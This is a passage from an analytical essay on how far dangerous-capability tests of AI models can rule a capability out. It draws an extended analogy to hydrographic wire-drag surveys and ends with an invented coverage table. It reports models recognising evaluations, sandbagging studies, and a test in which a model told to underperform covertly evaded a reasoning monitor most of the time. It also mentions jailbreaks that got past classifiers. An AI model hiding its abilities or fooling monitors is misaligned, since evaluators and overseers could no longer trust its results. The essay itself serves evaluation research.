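A smaller token budget alone could have reversed the result for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its quickest run, which cost about $50, used roughly 20 million if the price per token was the same. In a separate series of tests, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have failed Zero Energy all 12 times, which would have put an upper limit of about 22% on its success rate. That limit would have been correct for the model under the cap but badly misleading about the same model with a $168 budget.

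### A better model or better elicitation

A new test may find a capability that an old test did not, either because the model improved or because the testers got better at eliciting what it can do. If the model improved, the old result may still be right about the old model. If the elicitation improved, every earlier failure by the same model is in doubt, even if its weights are already public.

Some gains are easy to attribute to either a better model or better elicitation. Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra the same challenges, and Astra solved about two and a half times as many, which suggests it is the better model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 fully mastered five of six long cyber tasks under the 2.5-million-token cap. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so that improvement came from elicitation.

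The two causes also interact. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks than older ones, and solved them more consistently, when given the same budgets and software. Newer models also tended to gain more from a large budget. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate ability more with each generation and make progress look slower than it is.

Claude Mythos Preview is an intermediate case. In April 2026 it failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial network. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. It also completed The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three of ten for the earlier version. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the best systems can do.

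That is plausible, but luck could also have produced much of the change. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still come out ahead by at least this much about 18% of the time. If they were equally good at Cooling Tower and AISI had given the earlier version ten attempts, all three successes would have come from the newer version about 10% of the time.

### When a model recognises the test

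The *International AI Safety Report* warns that models now distinguish more often between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a system behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

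A model can suspect that it is being tested and still do its best, so the 96% figure does not measure how often the model held back. Nearly every cyber test is obviously an exercise, and the Astra models still broke through Zero Energy. The figure would also be easier to interpret if we knew how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary work. If that were also 96%, the suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use.

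The concern is still serious because the usual remedy, running more trials, doesn't address it. A lead line whose marks are a foot out of place gives the same wrong depth on every cast, and more casts only make the surveyor more confident in that depth.

The effect on a claim of absence can be worked out. Suppose a capable model would succeed in a share *p* of trials when it tries, but there is a chance *h* that it would hold back in all of them. Then

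chance of a clean result from a capable model = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The second part shrinks towards zero as the testers add trials, but *h* does not change. The table shows the probability that the model has the capability after a clean result, assuming that *p* is 10% and that the testers initially put this probability at 50%.

| Clean trials | *h* = 0 | *h* = 5% | *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
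| 10 | 26% | 28% | 32% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 4.8% | 16.7% |

If there is even a 5% chance that the model holds back in every trial, the last 900 trials add nothing. If it instead held back in a random half of the trials, the testers could compensate by running about twice as many. The damage comes from an error that every trial shares. An unintentional error, such as a broken tool or a confusing prompt, also limits what a clean result can prove if it affects every run.

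No one knows the right value of *h* for a given model. Anyone who starts at even odds and then claims to be 99% sure that a capability is absent has in effect assumed that *h* is about 1% or less. A model's test failures alone can't justify that assumption because, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case pointed out, a model may understand its situation and still not act on it.

### How long a result lasts

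People may be able to do more with a released model over time even if the released weights stay the same. Someone can write better attack software for it, as Booz Allen did, or fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). Computing also gets cheaper. If success rises by about 5.4 points with each doubling of the budget, as in AISI's illustration, then halving the price of computing adds about 5.4 points for the same money.

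Users can also run many copies of a model. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among separate attempts helped most with question-and-answer tasks and least with tasks where the model works step by step in a changing environment, as an intruder does. But copies don't have to work separately. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model built on progress a different model had made, which saved time and money. A test of one copy starting from scratch would not measure that saving.

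Progress in new models gives a rough idea of how quickly a comfortable margin can disappear. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured in a human expert's time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. If that length doubles every *D* months, and the dangerous task is *m* times as long as the longest a model can manage now, then

months until the best models reach it = *D* × log₂(*m*).

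For a task four times as long, that is 2*D*. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, which would have given 16 months of safety. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which would have given a little over nine. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A test scheduled using the November estimate could have been more than half a year late.

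This formula describes successive models under a fixed token cap, so it does not show how quickly better tools improve an old model. It is more useful to a developer that wants to extend a result to its next model without a full test.

Developers have made some commitments about retesting. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective computing combines the amount of computing with improvements in how well developers use it. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

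A fixed interval is crude, but it makes a retest due even if nobody has noticed a new danger. By 2026 even three months looked long for cyber capability, because the Cooling Tower result held for less than two. A late retest also has no automatic effect on a published score, whereas under the IHO's rules a chart loses a grade for each missed resurvey. Even an on-time survey can be out of date within weeks, as the Goodwin Sands showed.

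Commitments on elicitation have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for its promise to match the efforts of likely attackers. The developer lists fine-tuning, better prompts, added tools and groups of models working together, but does not say what resources it assumes attackers have or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning. An outsider therefore could not easily tell whether it had kept the promise.

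### Whether testers can limit the gap

Testers can answer part of this objection by rewarding the model for succeeding at the task, or training it on correct solutions, and then testing it again. If it still fails, weak prompting and deliberate underperformance both become less likely explanations.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reached a similar result with testers who did not know which of five models were underperforming. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance. It sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, so the testers could not treat every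 improvement as a sign of hidden ability.

That last problem matters less for a claim of absence than for catching a dishonest model. If a model shows a dangerous ability after a little training, a regulator should want to know, whether the training revealed the ability or created it. The more serious limitation is that researchers had built the underperformance into these models and had correct answers to train on. Underperformance that arises in some other way might be harder to remove. And for an attack no one has carried out, there may be no correct solution to train the model on.

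Comparing related models takes less work. If a new model scores well below its predecessor on dangerous tasks while beating it at everything else, testers have a good reason to investigate. This comparison can catch a problem in one model, but not one the whole family shares. Abilities also jump between versions for ordinary reasons, so a family's past scores leave a wide range of plausible scores for the next model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did.

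In 2024, Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* said that the field had no principled way to measure how hard testers had tried, or to put an upper limit on a model's capabilities. The first complaint is now partly out of date. Testers can plot success against computing time, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see both the effort and whether the curve has flattened. But tools and ideas have no comparable scale. Such a curve could not have shown that one piece of software would take Booz Allen's 15th-ranked model to the top.

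Training has probably come closest to providing an upper limit on ability, but it requires access to the model that outside testers often lack. OpenAI could train Sol on some of the Astra models' successful attacks on Zero Energy, demonstrations that did not exist when it released Sol in July. If Sol still failed against a similar network after that training, its failure would be much better evidence of inability.

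## Ruling out hazards without testing everything

Surveyors can use a wire drag to show that no rock in an area rises above a set depth, even though they have measured the depth almost nowhere. American hydrographers adopted the method because ordinary surveys found small pinnacles "only by chance", as Hawley explained in *Construction and Operation of the Wire Drag* (1919). By then they had dragged 4,000 square miles and found more than 3,000 uncharted obstructions. A similar method for AI would let testers rule out a dangerous capability without trying every task that might reveal it.

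### What makes a sweep valid

The drag of 1919 was a steel wire an eighth of an inch thick and often two or three miles long, which two launches pulled through the water. Weights held the wire down, buoys held it up, and the crew adjusted the lines between them as the tide rose and fell. If nothing stops the wire, the surveyors can reason as follows:

1. A rock stands on the seabed, so if its top is shallower than the wire, some part of it is at the wire's depth.
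2. The wire passed through the whole area at that depth.
3. Any rock in its path would have stopped it.
4. Nothing stopped it, so no rock in the area rises above that depth.

This argument does not depend on the rock's width or the seabed's smoothness. If there is a 50% chance that a 12-foot boulder lies in some area, a clean result from a survey like the one in 1939 barely changes that chance, but a clean sweep with a wire that misses one rock in 100 lowers it to about 1%.

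*Wire Drag Surveys, Pacific Coast, 1934-1937* (Rittenburg, 1937) reports that wire drags found 275 shoals in waters that modern surveys had already covered. The soundings had given little or no sign of at least three quarters of them. Rittenburg says that ordinary methods would have missed most of the new dangers near Blunt's Reef, California, "regardless of the spacing of lines". That can't be literally true, because lines closer together than a rock is wide must cross it, but no crew was going to run lines a few feet apart along miles of coast.

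A sweep can still miss hazards. If the launches go too fast, the wire lifts. Overlapping strips can leave uncovered patches, which Hawley calls splits. Mud, sand or gravel may not stop the wire at once, as rock does. Crews could guard against much of this by testing the wire's depth as they went, overlapping the strips generously and going back to sweep the splits.

They also had to know where the wire had been. Heck (1931) recalls towing a 500-foot drag through a coral reef at Key West in haze, when the crew could not fix their position. The drag touched nothing, so they thought they had found a channel, but they could never repeat the run. Heck concluded that the wire must have missed at least six large coral heads by inches.

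The equivalent for AI would be a barrier without gaps and a good reason to think that every route to the harm must cross it.

### Abilities that every route requires

If every route to some harm requires a particular ability that a model lacks, the model can't cause the harm by itself, however good it is at everything else. It could still help a person cause the harm, unless the person also lacks the ability and has no other way of getting it.

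The same reasoning works with probabilities, because an attack can't succeed more often than any step it requires:

chance of the whole attack ≤ chance of the necessary step.

Suppose that every way of stealing a company's files requires control of an administrator's account, and that a model fails to gain control in 299 independent trials. By the rule of three, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate at that step is below 1%. The same limit applies to the whole theft, so they don't need to test every combination of the steps before and after.

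The conclusion fails if there is another route. If the model also manages to copy the files from an unprotected backup 20% of the time, its overall success rate is at least 20%. The 299 failures do not reveal this route. Even people who know a system well can miss such a route, as AISI did with the misconfigured router on Zero Energy.

Testers still have to sample, because they need evidence that the model lacks the necessary ability. But they can use all their trials to test that one ability, which may be harmless to test. If the ability is necessary, it is also a valid proxy for the real task, since a model without it must fail that task.

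Weapons development seems to have bottleneck steps of this kind. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) draws on consultations with biosecurity experts and describes the processes as prone to failure, "frequently" with one or more bottleneck steps, so some processes may have none. Anthropic reasonably withheld details of the threats it had considered to avoid encouraging misuse, but this means outsiders can't check whether it missed a route.

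In April 2026 Anthropic made an argument close to this form about Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that the model could not significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make novel chemical or biological weapons capable of far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Its reason was that the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. In one trial, biologists with PhDs used the model to help construct catastrophic scenarios, and every plan they produced had critical flaws. Experts consistently constructed largely feasible ones.

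This is good evidence that the model could not replace expert judgement. It is weaker evidence that the model could not help a team that already has that judgement with the rest of the work needed to build the same weapon. Anthropic acknowledged uncertainty about how much the model might speed up such a team. That uncertainty is hard to dismiss because the threshold mentions teams with expert support.

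### From ruling out to being unable to rule out

*Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards for a model unless the company had determined that it was far enough below a danger threshold. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards, without having settled whether the model had reached the threshold. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

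Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be safely below that threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", but that the company was not claiming to know it was risky, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

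Other developers were in a similar position. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's decision to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google DeepMind's warning that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro could within months reach the company's threshold for helping novices.

The table shows how Anthropic's judgements have changed since then. The higher threshold referred to the next level of safeguards in 2025 and to novel weapons in 2026.

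| Date | Model | Helping people with basic training make known weapons | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out | Ruled out |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hard to be confident; safeguards applied | Judged not reached |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as present | Judged not reached, but less clearly |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Treated as present | Judged not reached |

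For known weapons, Anthropic no longer argues that its best models lack dangerous capabilities, and relies on safeguards instead. It still makes that argument for novel weapons, but with less confidence. *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold, but warns that evaluations of this depth would probably be too shallow for stronger models.

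Part of the reason is that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of the most concrete tests, and a test that a model passes can't support a claim that it lacks the ability. That left Anthropic with evidence such as performance trends, which it calls highly noisy, and the impressions of its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic also puts less weight on whether a single test rules a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk.

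A claim of absence can still be one part of such an assessment. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent harm. Anthropic lists as a limitation that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. If they are, the other claims would still partly support the assessment.

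### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a model from gaining an ability. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They left one model's training text unfiltered and, for others, first removed documents related to biological threats.

A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong version of the filter removed everything flagged, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version used a small AI classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and removed only about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

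The team then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice questions were easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

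Next, the team tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end. This also reduces the worry about deliberate underperformance, because a model can't hold back facts it never learned, and so much training would probably have revived any hidden knowledge.

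The filter is less complete than a wire, though. More than 90% of the documents passed the word list and got no further check, so the filter could have missed a dangerous passage in unusual language. Even if a filter caught 99% of 10,000 dangerous documents, 100 would remain.

Knowledge can also reach a model after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstracts. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the text.

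O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is fair for single facts but less convincing for a model that can combine hundreds of papers. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was already good at combining knowledge from several fields.

The filtered models were also small, and the tests measured their knowledge of facts rather than their ability to help make a weapon. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. Knowledge of hacking would probably be harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result.

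### Looking inside the model

Unlike a hydrographer, who has no complete record of the seabed, a developer has every weight in its model. It might therefore seem possible to inspect the weights and confirm that an ability is missing.

To prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an inspector would have to know every form in which the model could store the ability and show that none is present. The inspector would also have to show that no prompt or tool could lead the model to assemble the ability from other skills. Engineers can prove that a small neural network's output stays within set limits for every input in some range. But nobody has a mathematical definition of "able to break into a defended computer network", and such proofs are far out of reach for models with many billions of weights.

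Current methods are much better at finding an ability than at ruling one out. Researchers can identify patterns of internal activity that correlate with a concept, which is evidence that the model represents it. If they find no such pattern, the model may still represent the concept in a form they did not look for.

The circuit-breaking experiments show how a clean inspection could mislead. The technique is meant to erase simple traces of harmful knowledge from a model's internal activity, so an inspector looking for those traces might find nothing. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the altered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the protection quickly failed. That text could not have taught the models much about such threats, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores.

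Testers can also search for an ability by changing a model's internal signals directly. This can produce states that no prompt would, so a failed search is stronger evidence that the ability is absent than a failure to find a prompt. The search can still miss an ability the model has, though. In these experiments, the method worked surprisingly well on filtered models with multiple-choice questions, but not when the models couldn't compare the options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it had made the models better at guessing. If so, even a success would not show that the models had the knowledge.

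### Safety margins and surveyed channels

Near Blunt's Reef, the survey dragged a channel at least a mile wide to a depth of 35 feet or more. Rittenburg thought the channel would be safe for vessels drawing up to 24 feet if buoys were placed at the right points. The 11 feet of clearance could absorb the swell and small errors in the wire's depth. It did not have to allow for uncharted pinnacles, because dragging the wire had ruled those out.

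A margin above ordinary soundings gives much less protection. The IHO's guidance on zones of confidence warns that undetected hazards may exceed the stated depth accuracy. A captain who allows for the ±1.2 metres of a B rating in 10 metres of water is not protected from a pinnacle between the soundings. Heck once saw a pinnacle charted at 11 fathoms (66 feet). The drag caught on it four times, although each time the crew had set the wire to clear the least depth found so far, and the true depth proved to be 11 feet. A captain who had allowed ten feet for errors in the chart would still have overestimated the depth by 45 feet.

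Years of safe passages are not much reassurance either. At Port Orford, Oregon, ships drawing 20 feet or more had manoeuvred for several years near a pinnacle with only 16½ feet over it at low water. None had hit it, and nobody knew it was there until the drag caught on it in 1937.

A margin on an AI test has the same limit. Suppose a model scores 10% on a set of tasks and its developer thinks the danger begins at 30%. The gap allows for noisy results and somewhat better elicitation on those tasks, but not for an untested attack on which the model might succeed most of the time.

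Developers can also add a margin to their safeguards by blocking harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In August 2026 Anthropic cut its biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the requests it stopped blocking were all harmless, about 85% or more of the earlier blocks had been false alarms. Ships also accepted a longer route for a margin of safety, travelling four to eight miles further to avoid the inside passage at Blunt's Reef.

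A captain who stays in a channel that has been checked for hazards does not need to know what lies outside it. Similarly, if a developer restricts a model's tools, tasks or users, a claim that a dangerous capability is absent has to hold only under those restrictions. For example, testers don't need to show what a model could do online if it has no internet access and nobody can connect it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that with the earlier Fable 5, a weaker model answered risky queries. The weaker model's ability is what matters for those queries, and it is easier to argue that a weaker model can't do something dangerous.

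The classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 may be the closest thing in AI to a wire drag, because they monitor the model's inputs and outputs as people use it. They don't show that an ability is absent, but they are meant to stop users from reaching it. Some harmful text can still get past them. Anthropic reports that testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's protections, and that it found fixes for them. The comparison is also limited because some users deliberately try to get around the protections, while most captains want to stay in the channel.

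Restrictions also have to be in force wherever the safety argument assumes they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The number of chats doesn't show that anyone sought or received dangerous help, but an argument that relied on those filters would not have covered those chats. Similarly, a ship can still hit a hazard that has been charted. Heck describes a rock off Penobscot Bay, Maine, with 22 feet of water over it, which a drag crew found and charted. Some years later the new battleship *Arkansas* struck it, at a cost of $80,000, because the pilot was using an old chart.

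## A coverage statement for an AI evaluation

A navigator can look up the zone of confidence for a stretch of charted water in a few seconds, but nothing similar exists for AI models. To find out how thoroughly a developer tested a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a reader has to go through its system card, the safety report published with the model. System cards contain many of the facts a coverage statement would need, but they are spread over hundreds of pages, and developers seldom list the threats they didn't test for.

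### What developers disclose now

In 2025 critics complained that AI companies published test scores without explaining why the scores showed that a model was safe. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used a reporting standard with 23 criteria to check each chemical and biological test in three of the more detailed reports, those on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full and saying what result would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

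Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its predecessor o1. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. On a harder version, which the test's designers recommended only after OpenAI's report came out, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model had improved after all. DeepMind gave Gemini's scores on six tests without any human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini was ahead of human experts on three tests and possibly level with them on the rest. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

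The standard is called STREAM, and all three of these researchers had helped write it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, for reporting a single benchmark. A developer should state the number of questions, the exact model version and the elicitation methods. It should also state which scores would rule a capability out, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one example, the developer commits in advance to treat a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A developer can leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body that publicly vouches for them.

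McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a clear report of a bad test can get full marks. It also covers only one test at a time, so a developer could report every test perfectly and never mention a threat it didn't test, just as a surveyor could document every sounding without marking the edge of the survey.

Two system cards from September 2026 show how far reporting practice has progressed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the number of tasks in each of its main automated cyber tests, from 22 to 869, and warns that the results are only a lower bound on what the model can do. It also records that AISI could not complete its tests of how easily people can monitor the model when it works as an agent. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but it scored 90% if refusals count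 as correct answers. OpenAI reported both figures, which matters because they support opposite conclusions about whether Astra outperforms the experts.

Even so, some gaps are hard to spot. OpenAI judged that Astra was below its Critical threshold for biology because the model fell short on all four current tests. OpenAI names creative ideation and the design of new pathogens among the likely bottlenecks, but all four tests concern design. Testing design alone may be enough, since a model that can't do a necessary step can't complete the whole process. But OpenAI calls the bottlenecks a hypothesis and some of the score thresholds preliminary, and it plans to cover more routes to harm. A table with one row per bottleneck would have shown that no test covered ideation.

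Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also discloses several gaps. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It classed a test of online influence campaigns as inconclusive. But the card's summary of its main risk evaluations states that all of them used the final model, while the biology pages explain that several scores came from an earlier version without safety training. A column for the system version would have made this discrepancy hard to miss.

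Companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they plan to test and how they will respond, are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve of them on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. The scores measure written promises, so a company could do better or worse in practice. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall isn't due to missing science.

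### Who checked, and with what access

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without saying exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
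|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read outputs and reasoning; use versions without safety training or filters | Its instructions and tools, its safeguards, and an outline of its training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probabilities it gives to possible words | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also read and alter its internal signals | Also the developer's full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

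They match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change. The 20-day period comes from the Code, which describes it as appropriate for most evaluations.

In practice, evaluators often get less time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, too little for AL1 regardless of their access to the model. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. That information goes beyond what AL1 involves. A single access level would describe METR's work badly, so a coverage statement should list access and time separately.

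The list of things to disclose includes the percentage of the "distribution" that the evaluation set covers. Developers can currently estimate this percentage only for random samples of real use.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claims instead of the tests. It proposes that researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, list every safety claim they make about an advanced model. For each claim, they would state which version they tested, the test environment, the supporting software, and what remains uncertain.

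The authors would also put each claim in one of three tiers. In the first, anyone can rerun the test. In the second, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the sensitive material. In the third, even a confidential panel cannot see the material, so the authors must weaken the claim. They could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

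This last rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it penalizes secrecy. But it would cover conference papers, not system cards, and the confidential panel would begin with at most five papers a year. A regulator or a large customer could apply the same rule to system cards.

### An invented statement

The following table gives invented test results for an imaginary model, Model X, on three routes by which a cyberattack could cause serious harm. Model X failed every trial.

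| Route | Tasks | Effective trials | Rate bound (95%) | Elicitation | Access | Version | Date | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a small company's network from an employee's account | 400, three runs each | 600 | 0.5% | 50 million tokens a run; specialist tools; training on solved examples | Outside team; fine-tuning; 25 business days | Final, safeguards off | Oct–Nov 2026 | No human defenders; no network above 200 machines |
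| Disabling equipment in an industrial plant | 3, ten runs each | 5.5 | 42% | 2.5 million tokens a run; basic tools | Outside team; prompts only; 5 business days | Snapshot from six weeks before release, safeguards off | Sept 2026 | Most runs hit the token limit; one maker's equipment |
| Hiding malicious code in software that other firms install | None | 0 | None | None | None | None | Never | Nobody has built suitable tasks |

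To calculate the number of effective trials, the imaginary testers assumed a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, based on earlier models that had solved some of the tasks. The assumption makes little practical difference for the company network, where the bound would rise only from 0.5% to 0.75% if repeated runs added no information. For the industrial plant, the bound would rise from 42% to 63%.

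A reader may conclude from the company network tests that Model X, used by a skilled team with this budget, takes over such a network in less than 0.5% of attempts. That is a strong result, but it may not be enough, because if the true rate were 0.5% and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would cost about $1,000 at roughly $10 a run, the average AISI reported for runs of 50 million tokens. The tests also provide little evidence about a large company, or one whose staff are watching for intruders.

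The industrial plant tests support much less. If Model X could do these tasks most of the time with a small budget, it would very probably have succeeded at least once, but a success rate of one in three is still quite possible. A larger budget might also change the result, because GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest attack on Zero Energy seems to have used about 20 million tokens. A cautious reader would ask for more tasks and longer runs before relying on this failure.

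Nobody tested whether Model X could hide malicious code in other firms' software, so the table should change a reader's estimate of that ability only through what the other tests suggest about the model's general skill. More money for the existing testers would not help immediately, because someone first has to build the tasks.

The statement also needs to note that all its bounds assume Model X tried to succeed. OpenAI examined this problem by telling Astra to underperform and hide it. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. Training on solved examples reduces this worry for the company network, but the statement includes no similar reassurance about the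 industrial plant.

The table should also have a row for a model that succeeds at a task. Thorough testing may find dangerous capabilities, just as a thorough survey of a bay may find rocks, so the table would have to show both how well testers had searched and what they had found.

### Why one overall grade would mislead

If a regulator wants a single grade for Model X, the simplest method is to average the effective trials, which gives about 202 per route and, by the rule of three, a bound of 1.5%. That figure is too high for the company network, much too low for the industrial plant, and meaningless for the software attack that nobody tested.

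Adding the trials together instead gives about 605 trials and a bound of 0.5%. That bound would be a fair summary only if attackers chose routes in the same proportions as the testers, with about 99% targeting small company networks. Real attackers are more likely to choose whichever route works.

The regulator could also grade the model by its worst row, much as an area of sea must meet every condition of a ZOC category. Model X would then count as unassessed, as would nearly every other model, because there is always some route that nobody has tested. A developer could not raise its model's grade by improving the industrial tests as long as one row stayed empty.

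The worst-condition rule works better on a chart because the office applies it to each area separately, and the captain can plan a course through the better areas. A grade for each route could work the same way. The regulator might call a route "well tested" if the rate bound is low enough for the harm involved and an outside team had enough time and access. Customers could then look up the routes that concern them. A hospital, for example, might care much more about the software it installs than about industrial plants.

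### Objections

Whoever chooses the rows can make a model look better. If the developer merged the first two routes into "attacks on networks", the combined row would have 403 tasks and a bound of about 0.5%, and readers could no longer see that the industrial tests were weak.

An outside body should therefore draw up the list, as the EU Code already does for broad categories of risk, and developers should keep old rows when the list changes. The statement should not give a percentage covered, because that figure, like the percentages in Bench-2-CoP, would depend on what someone chose to count. It should always end with a row for routes not on the list, marked "never assessed", so that readers don't assume a filled-in table covers every route.

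Publishing gaps could also help attackers. This is a serious difference from nautical charts, which few people use to cause harm. An attacker who reads that nobody has tested Model X on malicious code in shared software might try that first.

But an empty row shows only that nobody knows whether the route works, and an attacker can find out by trying it. Buyers and regulators usually can't, so secrecy hurts them more. Details about a gap are more sensitive than its existence, and developers can give them to a trusted third party, as STREAM allows. In biology, even the name of a route may be dangerous. The public table could then say that an independent body has reviewed a withheld row, and the developer would have to limit its public claims accordingly, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

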